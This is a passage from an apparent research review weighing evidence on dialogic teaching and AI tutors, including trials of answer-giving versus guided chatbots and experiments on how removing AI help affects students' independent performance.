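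Teachers in this trial got far more support than two days of training. Over 20 weeks they worked through eleven cycles in which they set a target, taught, recorded their lessons on video or audio, and discussed the recordings with a mentor from their own school. Each teacher also had three days of training, and each mentor had four.

*Dialogic Teaching* (Jay, Willis and colleagues, 2017) compared 38 schools that used the programme, with 2,492 pupils aged 9 and 10, with 38 schools that taught as usual, with 2,466 pupils. Based on commercial tests taken at the end, the evaluators had moderate confidence that the programme produced two months of extra progress in English and science and one month in maths. However, seven of the 38 programme schools never returned their tests, and the final analysis left out 21% of all pupils.

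More than a year later the same pupils sat their national tests, and the evaluators obtained scores for 98% of them. *Dialogic Teaching* (Thomas, Jay and colleagues, 2019), an addendum to the original report, reported very small effects that could easily be due to chance.

| Trial | Schools (programme / comparison) | English or reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy for Children, 2013 | 22 / 26 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
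| Philosophy for Children, larger trial | 75 / 123 | no extra progress | no extra progress |
| Dialogic Teaching, straight after 20 weeks | 38 / 38 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Dialogic Teaching, national tests the next year | 38 / 38 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In science, which only the commercial tests covered, the effect was 0.12.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have worn off, teachers may have stopped teaching this way, or the commercial tests may have been more sensitive. They had no data on what schools did in the meantime. The missing schools do not explain the drop, because the 31 schools that took part fully did no better on the national tests than all 38 together. The drop may also be smaller than it looks, because an effect of about 0.1 would fit within the margins of error for both the English result (0.00 to 0.30) and the later reading result (−0.09 to 0.14).

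### From group talk to a pupil's own essay

The English evaluators scored reading, maths, science and general reasoning, but not how well pupils argue, so their trials tested skills rather far from those the lessons taught. A child could learn to answer objections and still get the same mark for long division. American researchers have tested something closer to what the lessons teach by having students write an argument alone.

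*Influence of Oral Discussion on Written Argument* (Reznitskaya, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) studied *collaborative reasoning*, in which small groups read a text and then discuss a question open to disagreement. The students run the discussion themselves and have to take a position, back it with evidence and challenge one another. After five weeks of these discussions, students from three classrooms wrote persuasive essays, as did students from three similar classrooms that had not held them. The essays by students who had taken part in the discussions contained more relevant arguments, counterarguments and rebuttals, and used the text more.

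The result did not hold when Reznitskaya, Glina and colleagues (2012) tested Philosophy for Children. In *Examining transfer effects from dialogic discussions to new tasks and contexts*, they randomly assigned twelve fifth-grade classrooms to philosophy sessions or regular lessons. They analysed 36 transcripts and confirmed that the philosophy classes had more genuine dialogue. Every student then completed an interview, wrote a persuasive essay and recalled a written argument. The two groups performed about equally on all three tasks.

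This failure is more troubling than the one in the 198 English schools, where many teachers had not given the lessons. Here the lessons changed the classroom talk, but the students still did no better when reasoning alone. This study also has the better design of the two American studies, with twice as many classrooms and random assignment. Its result casts serious doubt on the hope that good conversation will by itself turn into good private reasoning. Reznitskaya and Gregory (2013), in *Student Thought and Classroom Language*, reviewed the research on how dialogic teaching might work and pointed out inconsistencies in it.

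Other studies of collaborative reasoning did find transfer. In *Instructional discourse and argumentative writing*, Morris, Miller and colleagues followed fifth graders in two urban districts through a unit on wolves, which some classes studied in collaborative groups and others through direct instruction. Students from the groups later wrote better essays on an unrelated topic, giving more reasons and more often recognizing that the question had different sides.

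Zhang, Lopez Wui and colleagues describe that result in *Improving Argumentative Writing of Sixth-Grade Adolescents Through Dialogic Inquiry of Socioscientific Issues* (2023) and report their own later trial of a four-week version in a Texas school where over half the students were not native English speakers. Three science classes studied whether the US government should spend more or less on space exploration. Each week they read a balanced text, argued about it in small groups for about ten minutes, filled in a chart with arguments for both sides, and wrote a short piece of their own. Their teachers had one day of training. Three other classes had ordinary space science lessons.

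Afterwards, everyone read a text about research in Antarctica and wrote an essay on whether to fund it. The students who had argued about space wrote longer essays (106 words on average, compared with 73), and more of them gave more than one reason (89%, compared with 60%). They were also more likely to link several steps into a chain of cause and effect (19%, compared with 3%), such as melting ice raising sea levels and rising seas flooding cities.

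The trial students were not reliably better than the comparison students at addressing the opposing side. About 24% criticised the option they rejected, compared with 15% of the comparison students, but this difference could be due to chance. Only one of the 70 conceded a weakness in their own position. After four weeks of filling in charts for both sides, most still wrote one-sided essays, which is consistent with Kuhn and Crowell's students needing years to learn this skill.

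The Antarctic question was also similar to the space question, since both were about whether to fund research, so this is near transfer. The comparison classes had done almost no discussion and little writing of arguments, so the weekly writing could account for much of the gain. In Kuhn and Crowell's study, by contrast, the comparison students had written more.

### What talk needs around it

Talk-based teaching seems to need time to work. Most teachers in the Dialogic Teaching trial thought two terms were too short to make the approach a habit, and the evaluators recommended a trial of two to three years. But the larger trial of Philosophy for Children lasted two years and found no effect, so a longer trial does not help if schools spend the time on something else.

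The evidence on training is more encouraging. Rapanta (2021), in *Can teachers implement a student-centered dialogical argumentation method across the curriculum?*, gave four Portuguese secondary teachers twelve hours of training in a ten-session version of Kuhn's curriculum. Each taught the same topic to two classes, one with the curriculum and one with no arguing between students. The 211 students wrote final essays, which were scored on a scale that gave extra credit for points against the writer's own side. The classes that had argued averaged 8.2 and the others 3.6. Using the same teacher for both classes removes one weakness of Kuhn and Crowell's study. But the teachers were volunteers with about 25 years' experience who already used discussion, researchers sat in on the lessons, and the essays were on the topic the students had just practised. The study shows that good teachers can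 run such a programme with a detailed plan, but it doesn't show that most teachers will.

Philosophy for Children may also leave too much room for agreement. Its pupils choose a question that interests them, which may not divide the class as Kuhn's topics do. Collaborative reasoning, by contrast, requires students to challenge each other. In *exploratory talk*, students question each other's ideas and give reasons for doing so. *From exploratory talk to abstract reasoning* argues that this improves children's scores even on abstract reasoning tests. In one such study, summarised by Gorard and colleagues, 60 children in three schools had nine lessons in exploratory talk and then improved more than a comparison group on a test of visual patterns. That would be far transfer, but the study was about as small as those whose effects shrank when repeated in more schools. None of the large trials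 compared classes that disagreed with classes that merely talked, so the case for disagreement still rests mostly on small experiments like Iordanou and Kuhn's.

The English programmes also did not regularly require each pupil to argue alone. Gorard and colleagues were not surprised that writing failed to improve, since the philosophy sessions involved no writing. In a circle of thirty, a quiet child can listen to a good argument every week without making one. Zhang and colleagues had each student write after every discussion, and Rapanta's sessions ended with an essay written without notes. An AI partner would give every pupil a turn to speak without thousands of teachers having to be trained. Schools would still need to protect time for it in the timetable, which many of the English schools failed to do, and to set a task afterwards that each pupil does without the chatbot.

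## A maths trial in Turkey with two kinds of AI tutor

In autumn 2023, a large high school in Turkey let some of its students practise maths with an AI tutor and then examined all of them without one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. The trial tests whether talking one problem through with an AI helps a student solve the next one alone, though the conversations were about maths problems and were not dialogic argument.

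### Practice with AI, then an exam without it

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the term, which together covered about 15% of its maths curriculum. The teacher began each session by reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and finally sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem drew on the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, and graders from outside the school marked them.

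The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions, which differed only in how students practised. The control classes used their textbooks and notes. In the other two conditions, every student had a laptop with a chat window that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study, includes both sets of instructions for GPT-4. For some classes, the researchers built an answer-giving assistant called GPT Base. Its short prompt contained the practice problem and told GPT-4 to tutor the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who typed "what is the answer?" therefore usually got it.

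The remaining classes used GPT Tutor, a guided tutor with a much longer prompt. GPT-4 was instructed to ask students for their work so far and where they were stuck before offering help. It was to reveal as little as possible at first and more if they kept struggling, but never the full solution. If a student simply typed in the right answer, it was to confirm the answer and ask for an explanation.

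Teachers also wrote notes for GPT-4 on every problem. One problem asks for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For this problem, the teachers gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. They suggested opening with a question about the slopes of parallel lines and warned that some students would misread the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

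| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Answer-giving assistant | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students with the answer-giving assistant scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the answer-giving group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the guided group scored about the same. Each AI group's score is the control average plus the effect that Bastani and colleagues estimated.

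The percentages look large because the scores were low. The 17% drop is 5.4 points out of 100, an effect size of about −0.2, which is still larger than most of the gains in the English trials of talk-based teaching. This is the main estimate, which adjusts for factors such as students' previous grades and their teachers. The simpler comparison of averages that the researchers had registered in advance gives a drop of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

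The guided tutor's effect on exam scores was close to zero, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 2 points (an effect size of about 0.08). The guided tutor therefore prevented the harm, but its students did no better than the control group on the exam, even though they had scored more than twice as much in practice.

Students in both AI groups misjudged how well they had done. In a short survey after each exam, the answer-giving group rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control group did, although they had done worse. The guided group rated their exam performance higher than the control group did and found the practice more useful. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have AI help. Compared with the control group, the guided group offered 3.7 more minutes and the answer-giving group 2.2 more.

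### Hints or correct answers?

Bastani and colleagues think students used the answer-giving assistant as a crutch. In the chat logs, those students most often began by pasting in the problem or asking for the answer. Students with the guided tutor also did this at first, but by the fourth session their most common opening message was their own attempt at the problem.

Students don't seem to have learned faulty methods from the assistant. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a faulty method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic slip in 8%. Students did worse in practice on the problems that GPT-4 often got wrong. If they had learned the faulty methods, they should also have done especially badly on the matching exam problems, but the methods had no reliable effect on the exam. Arithmetic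 slips lowered practice scores about as much as faulty methods did, even though high-school students could have caught them. Both findings suggest that students were copying answers without reading the working.

That is decent evidence about why the answer-giving assistant did harm, but weaker evidence about why the guided tutor did not, because the guided tutor differed in two ways. It gave hints instead of answers, and it had the teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, so it rarely made errors. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers would have needed an answer-giving assistant with the teachers' solutions and a hint-giving tutor without them.

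GPT-4's accuracy may have affected the results. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated harm in the exam falls from 5.4 points to 3.5, with a margin of error that includes zero. The trial did not test whether hints protect learning, though that is the most natural reading of its results.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a later study of students using a general-purpose assistant for their assignments, does not support that reading. Students who received more hints and fewer solutions did not score reliably better on three exams without AI, after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and how the students talked to the assistant. But this is a weak test, because more than 95% of the assistant's replies explained or solved the problem, so few students received many hints.

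The GPT-4 of 2023 is also several generations old, and current models rarely get school maths wrong. A guided tutor would now need the teachers' solutions much less. The effect of better models on an answer-giving assistant is harder to predict, because students would copy fewer wrong methods but would also have less reason to check anything. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no reliable difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. This is some evidence that the Turkish result did not depend on the model, but those two models cover only a small part of the progress since 2022.

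The trial was also limited to one subject in one school over four sessions. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering", and that much more work was needed on long-term learning.

### Tutors compared with ordinary lessons or none

Other trials of designed tutors have found gains. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, answers its title question with a "conditional yes". The answer depends partly on whether a study measures immediate performance, lasting learning or transfer. What the comparison group did matters just as much. In Turkey, the control students spent the same time on the same problems with their textbooks, which is a demanding comparison.

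The World Bank's trial in Nigeria used an easier one. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a lottery for after-school English sessions among students of about 15 who signed up at nine public schools in Benin City. Over six weeks in 2024, the winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with each pair of students sharing a computer. Each session started with a prompt that set Copilot up as a tutor and discouraged it from simply giving answers. Teachers kept the pairs on task but did not teach.

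Everyone then took a monitored multiple-choice test on paper, without assistance. The lottery winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the losers, and 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year. Both tests measured knowledge of the English curriculum rather than reasoning.

The losers got no extra lessons, while the winners got up to 18 more hours of supervised English, so some or all of the gain could have come from the hours and not the chatbot. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues made statistical corrections for this, and the effects stayed positive. When they left out the largest school, the effect on the overall test, which also had questions about AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In a review for the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code and reproduced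 every result, but that rules out only errors in the calculations.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that students there normally improve by only about 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the comparison partly reflects how little they learn in school. They also project gains of more than one standard deviation from a full year of sessions, based on the untested assumption that every further session would help as much as the ones they observed.

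Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classes. Over eight weeks, half the classes spent about half of their regular maths lessons on Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' experiments, this mode asks guiding questions and offers step-by-step help instead of direct answers.

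Classes that used Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in maths than the comparison classes. With only 24 classes in each group, the true effect could be close to zero or close to half a standard deviation. The comparison classes did not use Gemini in their lessons, so a test shared by both groups probably did not allow it, but Google does not state this in its summary. Google was also testing its own product, although it had registered its plan in advance. The trial is still better evidence than the Nigerian one that a guided tutor can beat schools' usual teaching, because the AI lessons replaced other maths lessons.

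In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard ran a trial comparing an AI tutor with good teaching, which they published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the design. The 194 students in a physics course for life scientists had one lesson at home with the tutor and another in class, where they did active learning in groups with an instructor. Half started with the tutor and half with the class, and they swapped the next week. The average test score was 4.4 after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class, and in the preliminary analysis, the learning gain from the tutor was about double that from the class.

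Kestin and Miller's team wrote instructions for each lesson, so their tutor followed a lesson plan. It also introduced new material, whereas the Turkish tutors helped with topics a teacher had already covered. Students may gain more from a patient explanation when an idea is new to them. But the test covered only that week's physics lesson. The *Gazette* doesn't report whether students could use AI during the test, which matters more when half of them are studying at home.

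### Teaching students to use the tutor

When nearly every student has a chatbot, a school can no longer choose whether students use one, but it may be able to change how they use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested whether it could in an econometrics course at a Chilean university. Gallegos built an assistant from ten semesters of course materials and made it available to everyone.

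Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received emails encouraging them to try the assistant. These students were more likely to use it, but their grades did not reliably improve. Before the final exam, about half of the students, chosen at random, received three emails about how to use it. One contained a prompt to copy, which asked the assistant to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer, ask diagnostic questions and leave each next step to the student. Another asked it to write practice questions and correct the student's answers.

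The students who received this guidance scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final exam, and their pass rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the other group's 65%. Gallegos had separate scores for each part of the exam for 194 of the 289 students. Among them, the whole gain came from the open-response questions, where students have to construct an answer, rather than from multiple choice. Gallegos does not mention a rule against AI, but students sat the exam on paper in their course sections, which makes AI use unlikely. Of the course trials here, this one came closest to measuring reasoning, although the reasoning was about econometrics that students had just studied.

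The effect is surprisingly large for three emails that students received within two days of the exam. The guidance raised the share who used the assistant at all by only 11 points, from 49%. The emails came from the course's coordinators and named particular topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and two statistical models, so students may have taken them as tips about what to revise. Gallegos argues that the emails added no course content, but he accepts that his estimate covers the whole package of advice. A better control group would have received emails that named the same topics without advice about AI.

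Other evidence suggests that how students use AI matters. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a short experiment in which gains on unaided tests lasted a week for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Beyond Access* (2026) found a similar pattern in an undergraduate statistics course. On a quiz without help, students who used AI for guidance scored 23 points higher than students who did not use it. On the final exam the gap was 14 points, which could be due to chance. But the students chose for themselves how to use AI, and the more diligent ones may have chosen the guided approach.

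The choice of practice problems matters too. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Pennsylvania trial in which close to 800 high-school students in Taiwan learned Python with an AI tutor that withheld answers. Half of them worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm set the difficulty of each problem based on the student's progress and messages to the chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton reports that after five months, the students with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a programming exam taken without AI. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial shows the value of better sequencing but not whether either group did better than it would have without AI.

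### A gap that persists, and a test of general reasoning

The Turkish pattern of better practice scores without better exam scores has also appeared at university level. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) studied a tutor called GPTutor in a course on mathematical proofs, where half the students got access earlier than the rest. The early group scored 2.7 points higher on homework, but the difference disappeared once everyone had the tutor. Homework gains did not carry over to the exams, which students took alone, for either group. Proofs are closer to general reasoning than a test of English grammar is, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping that chat-based help will build general reasoning.

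*StudentBench* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It used questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study meant to measure verbal and quantitative reasoning. Students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, then took a second test with different questions. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but never saw the second test. To guard against cheating and careless answers, the researchers dropped sessions in which students answered too fast or kept switching browser tabs.

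Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones, and they improved at new questions of the same kind (near transfer). Coaching for an admissions test can also teach the format of the questions along with the reasoning. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it did not measure how much the students would remember a month later.

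## Experiments that take the AI away

Over the weeks of a school trial, much besides the AI can affect the final exam results. Some researchers have used a shorter design, giving people an AI for a few minutes, then removing it and testing what they can do alone. The best-known example is *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and four colleagues. They ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

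### Twelve problems with help and three without

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to problems with three steps. About half had a GPT-5 chat window. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the window disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 without AI. Both groups saw the correct solution after entering a wrong answer, so the controls could learn as they went.

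The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, and the controls solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, to remove people who could not do basic fractions, and a person with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group.

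If the AI group had lost the same share of people as the control group, another 44 would have dropped out. If all 44 had scored zero on the last three problems, the rest would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would have disappeared. That is an extreme assumption, because someone who is weak at fractions can still get 3/4 ÷ 1/2 right. Still, we can't tell from the first experiment how large the harm was.

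The researchers saw the flaw and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers dropped only those who got none right or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI group's chat window. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

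The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and asked how the author of the second would respond to the first. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three without it. Of the three experiments, this one came closest to testing whether people can follow an argument, though they only had to pick the right reply from four options.

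| Last three problems, alone | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All three differences in problems solved are larger than chance would easily produce. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the second and third experiments are good evidence that the AI caused the lower scores.

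These results are weaker evidence that people lost an ability they already had. One of the last three fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared among the practice problems. Control participants had either solved it before or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while someone with the AI might have pasted the answer without looking at it. Part of the gap is therefore due to ordinary practice that the AI group missed.

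### Whether people gave up

Every problem had a "skip" button. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants who tried and failed lost only the effort. Liu and colleagues therefore use skipping to measure *persistence*, the willingness to keep working on a hard problem without help.

They go too far in calling it independent of ability. People are more likely to skip a problem when they have no idea how to start it, so a group with more weak members will skip more. The button also measures persistence when nothing is at stake. Someone who earns a flat $2.60 for the session has a sensible reason to skip, and might try much harder on a task with real consequences, such as a tax return.

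The evidence on skipping is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The faulty exclusion rule could have produced the difference in the first experiment, and the difference in the corrected version was small enough to be chance. The reading experiment found a reliable difference, but only about 20 of 255 questions were skipped in the AI group, compared with two or three of 249 among the controls. The researchers also counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip. So the evidence is fairly strong that brief AI use lowers scores, but only suggestive that it makes people give up.

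Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for a loss of persistence, but tested neither. The first is that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so the same fraction problem feels like more work. This would reinforce itself, because each task a person hands over would make the next one feel harder to do alone. The second is that a person who never struggles with a problem alone doesn't find out what she can do, so she has little reason to believe that two more minutes would get her to the answer.

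An experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* complicates the second explanation. People who had solved a game puzzle with an AI later rated their success on puzzles they did alone at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for players who had never had the AI, although the two groups had done about equally well. This fits the idea that AI distorts people's sense of their own ability, but the distortion here is toward overconfidence, and overconfident people ought to keep trying longer.

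Critics have questioned whether the drop reflects anything lasting. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* calls the experiments a "clean withdrawal demonstration". On this view, people's effort fell because they stopped getting a quick reward, a pattern behavioural psychologists call extinction. A simpler objection is that many in the AI group had to switch from typing requests to solving fractions themselves, while the controls had already practised on 12 problems. Removing the controls' side panel matched the change on the screen but not this change in activity.

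Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after taking the AI away, and they say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use. A test the next day would distinguish a passing disruption from a loss of learning.

### A week later and 45 days later

Two randomised trials did wait, and they reached opposite results.

Contractor and Reyes ran two sessions, about a week apart, with 210 students at Middlebury College. In the first session, the students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of them could use ChatGPT, and 69% of those did, mostly to have concepts explained. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. The students who had been allowed ChatGPT got 63% right, compared with 56% for the others, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations. On a longer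 test in the second session, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations.

This is the main counterexample to Liu and colleagues, but it has weaknesses. The students with ChatGPT also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have raised their scores. Those with the lowest grades gained the most on the day, 0.40 standard deviations, but had lost almost all of that gain a week later. The tests covered knowledge of the topic. Independent graders scored the essays for structure and use of evidence, among other things, and found no reliable difference between the groups in the first session, even though one group had written with ChatGPT.

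In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on an AI topic. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use ChatGPT or to one limited to books, articles and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them to a session without saying that it was a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the other group.

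Only 85 of the 120 students came back for the test, in nearly equal numbers from each group. Nobody checked whether the comparison students had avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger. A more serious problem is that the article describes each student as preparing one topic, while the test covered the whole set, so it is unclear how much of the test was on material a student had studied. Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. But there was no test right after the presentations, and the article's forgetting curves start both groups at an assumed 100%, so the ChatGPT users may just have learned less to begin with.

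Study time may explain why the two trials disagree. Barcaui's ChatGPT users reported studying for 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the score gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. At Middlebury, the students sat in a supervised room and spent about the same total time with or without ChatGPT. Those who had it spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. The students also knew that tests were coming, and each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery. AI may therefore help people learn when they spend the time it saves on the subject, and harm learning when they use it to finish early. Neither trial deliberately varied study time, so this is only a plausible explanation.

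Longer studies of ordinary use fit this pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview of such research, describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Students who took up AI got higher homework scores but lower closed-book exam scores. Neither study assigned AI use at random, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the results.

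Some experiments have found no harm. The same overview reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a decision-making task and found neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which participants looked for the root cause of a problem, with or without AI, and then answered questions about the task alone. People who had used AI did no worse, and those with less education did modestly better. The researchers avoid calling this gain learning because the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, not a new one.

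### What people did with the AI

An average can include people who used AI in very different ways. At the end of their second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants with AI how they had mainly used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in score since the easy problems at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
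| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

The people who asked the AI for answers did worse than the controls, while those who asked for hints matched the controls. The hint users may have been stronger to begin with, so this doesn't show that hints protect people. The 37 people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the controls, who also worked without it. Having access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The three problems at the beginning showed no reliable difference between the groups, but they may have been too easy to reveal one.

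If the more capable people tended not to use the AI, the less capable probably tended to ask it for answers, and they would have scored below the control average anyway. The control group mixes all these kinds of people, so it is a poor comparison for any one of them. To learn whether hints protect people, researchers have to randomly assign some people to get only hints, as the Turkish maths trial did with its guided tutor.

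*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* came closer to this by varying how many points people lost for getting help. Wu and colleagues gave 124 adults puzzles that required putting six objects in order from five clues. In the middle stage, some people could ask to see the correct position of one object. A correct solution earned one point, and these people were randomly assigned to lose either a tenth of a point or nearly twice that per request. Those who lost a tenth of a point per request asked 6.7 times on average, and the others asked 3.3 times.

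All three groups got faster with practice. In the last stage, without help, people who had never had AI placed 1.95 more correct objects per minute than they had at the start. The gain was 1.66 for people who had paid the higher price for AI help and 1.32 for those who had paid the lower price. This order is what we would expect if easy help displaces practice, but the differences pass only a looser statistical test than researchers normally use. All three groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had paid the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI.

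That result is causal, though weak. The link between reasoning on one's own and gaining skill is only a correlation, and the range of uncertainty runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

In the board-game study, participants finished a half-played game of Connect Four or Othello with help from GPT-5.5, which would give them the best move on request. They then finished similar games alone. In Othello, where the player with more of the 64 discs wins, people with the assistant ended the first game with 27 discs on average, against 22 for a group of 100 who played without it. In the later games, which everyone played alone, the groups differed by only a quarter of a disc. Chance could easily explain that gap, so there was no detectable harm or lasting benefit from the AI.

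Two players in the study used the assistant very differently. One began with "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player won narrowly, with 33 discs, after a 68-second conversation, and then averaged 24 discs alone, below the typical 28.5. The other asked whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones and lost badly, with 19 discs, but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. The second player rated the assistant poorly and complained that it mostly said to think about the opponent's options.

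The researchers picked these two as extreme cases, but the wider pattern was similar. People who often asked for the next move did better with the assistant and worse without it. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages were the only group that clearly beat people who had never had AI, getting 1.8 more discs per game when playing alone. These are correlations. The researchers adjusted for earlier skill, but their measures of it barely predicted how well people played, even in the group without AI, so differences in skill could still explain the results.

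### A chatbot that gave way

Liu and colleagues doubt that a better style of conversation can solve the problem. They write that Socratic chatbots and limits on use may help "at the margins" but will amount to "band-aids", because people will still be tempted to let an AI do the whole task if it can. They would prefer companies to build AI systems that develop what people can do without them. But they call it an open question whether a Socratic AI could keep the benefits of help without reducing persistence, and they think the results for hint users make it worth testing.

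Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, give an example of the temptation. They studied 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs that used the GPTutor system. They had told its chatbot to withhold final answers and use Socratic questions and partial hints. In one conversation, a student answered the guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer". Each time, the chatbot supplied a larger step of the proof but still asked the student to explain it.

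Because the order in which students got access was random, the study can show the effect of access. While only the early group had GPTutor, it scored 2.6 points higher on homework than the later group. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.5 points lower, with a margin of error from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher. The design and the size of the homework gain are so close to those of the proof course in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* that the two papers may describe the same students, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

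Once everyone had access, every 100 extra messages a student sent to the chatbot were associated with an exam score about 3 points lower. Less confident students sent more messages. Chen and colleagues adjusted for confidence and for the previous exam, but students who began to struggle after that exam would also have had more to ask, which could explain some of the association. GPTutor had a separate page that commented on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt, and students who used that page more did no worse on the exam.

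In Chen and colleagues' randomised comparison, telling a chatbot to be Socratic did not improve exam results, even with a feedback page alongside it. They recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, but their correlations are too weak to support a rule that firm.

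## Doctors and programmers who worked with AI

Students who rely on an AI tutor may fail to learn a skill, while experienced doctors who use AI risk losing one they already have, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence that AI can cause deskilling comes from Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Their AI drew marks on a screen and held no conversation, so the case is only indirect evidence about dialogue. But it does test whether experts get worse at a task once a machine helps with it.

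### Experienced doctors in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

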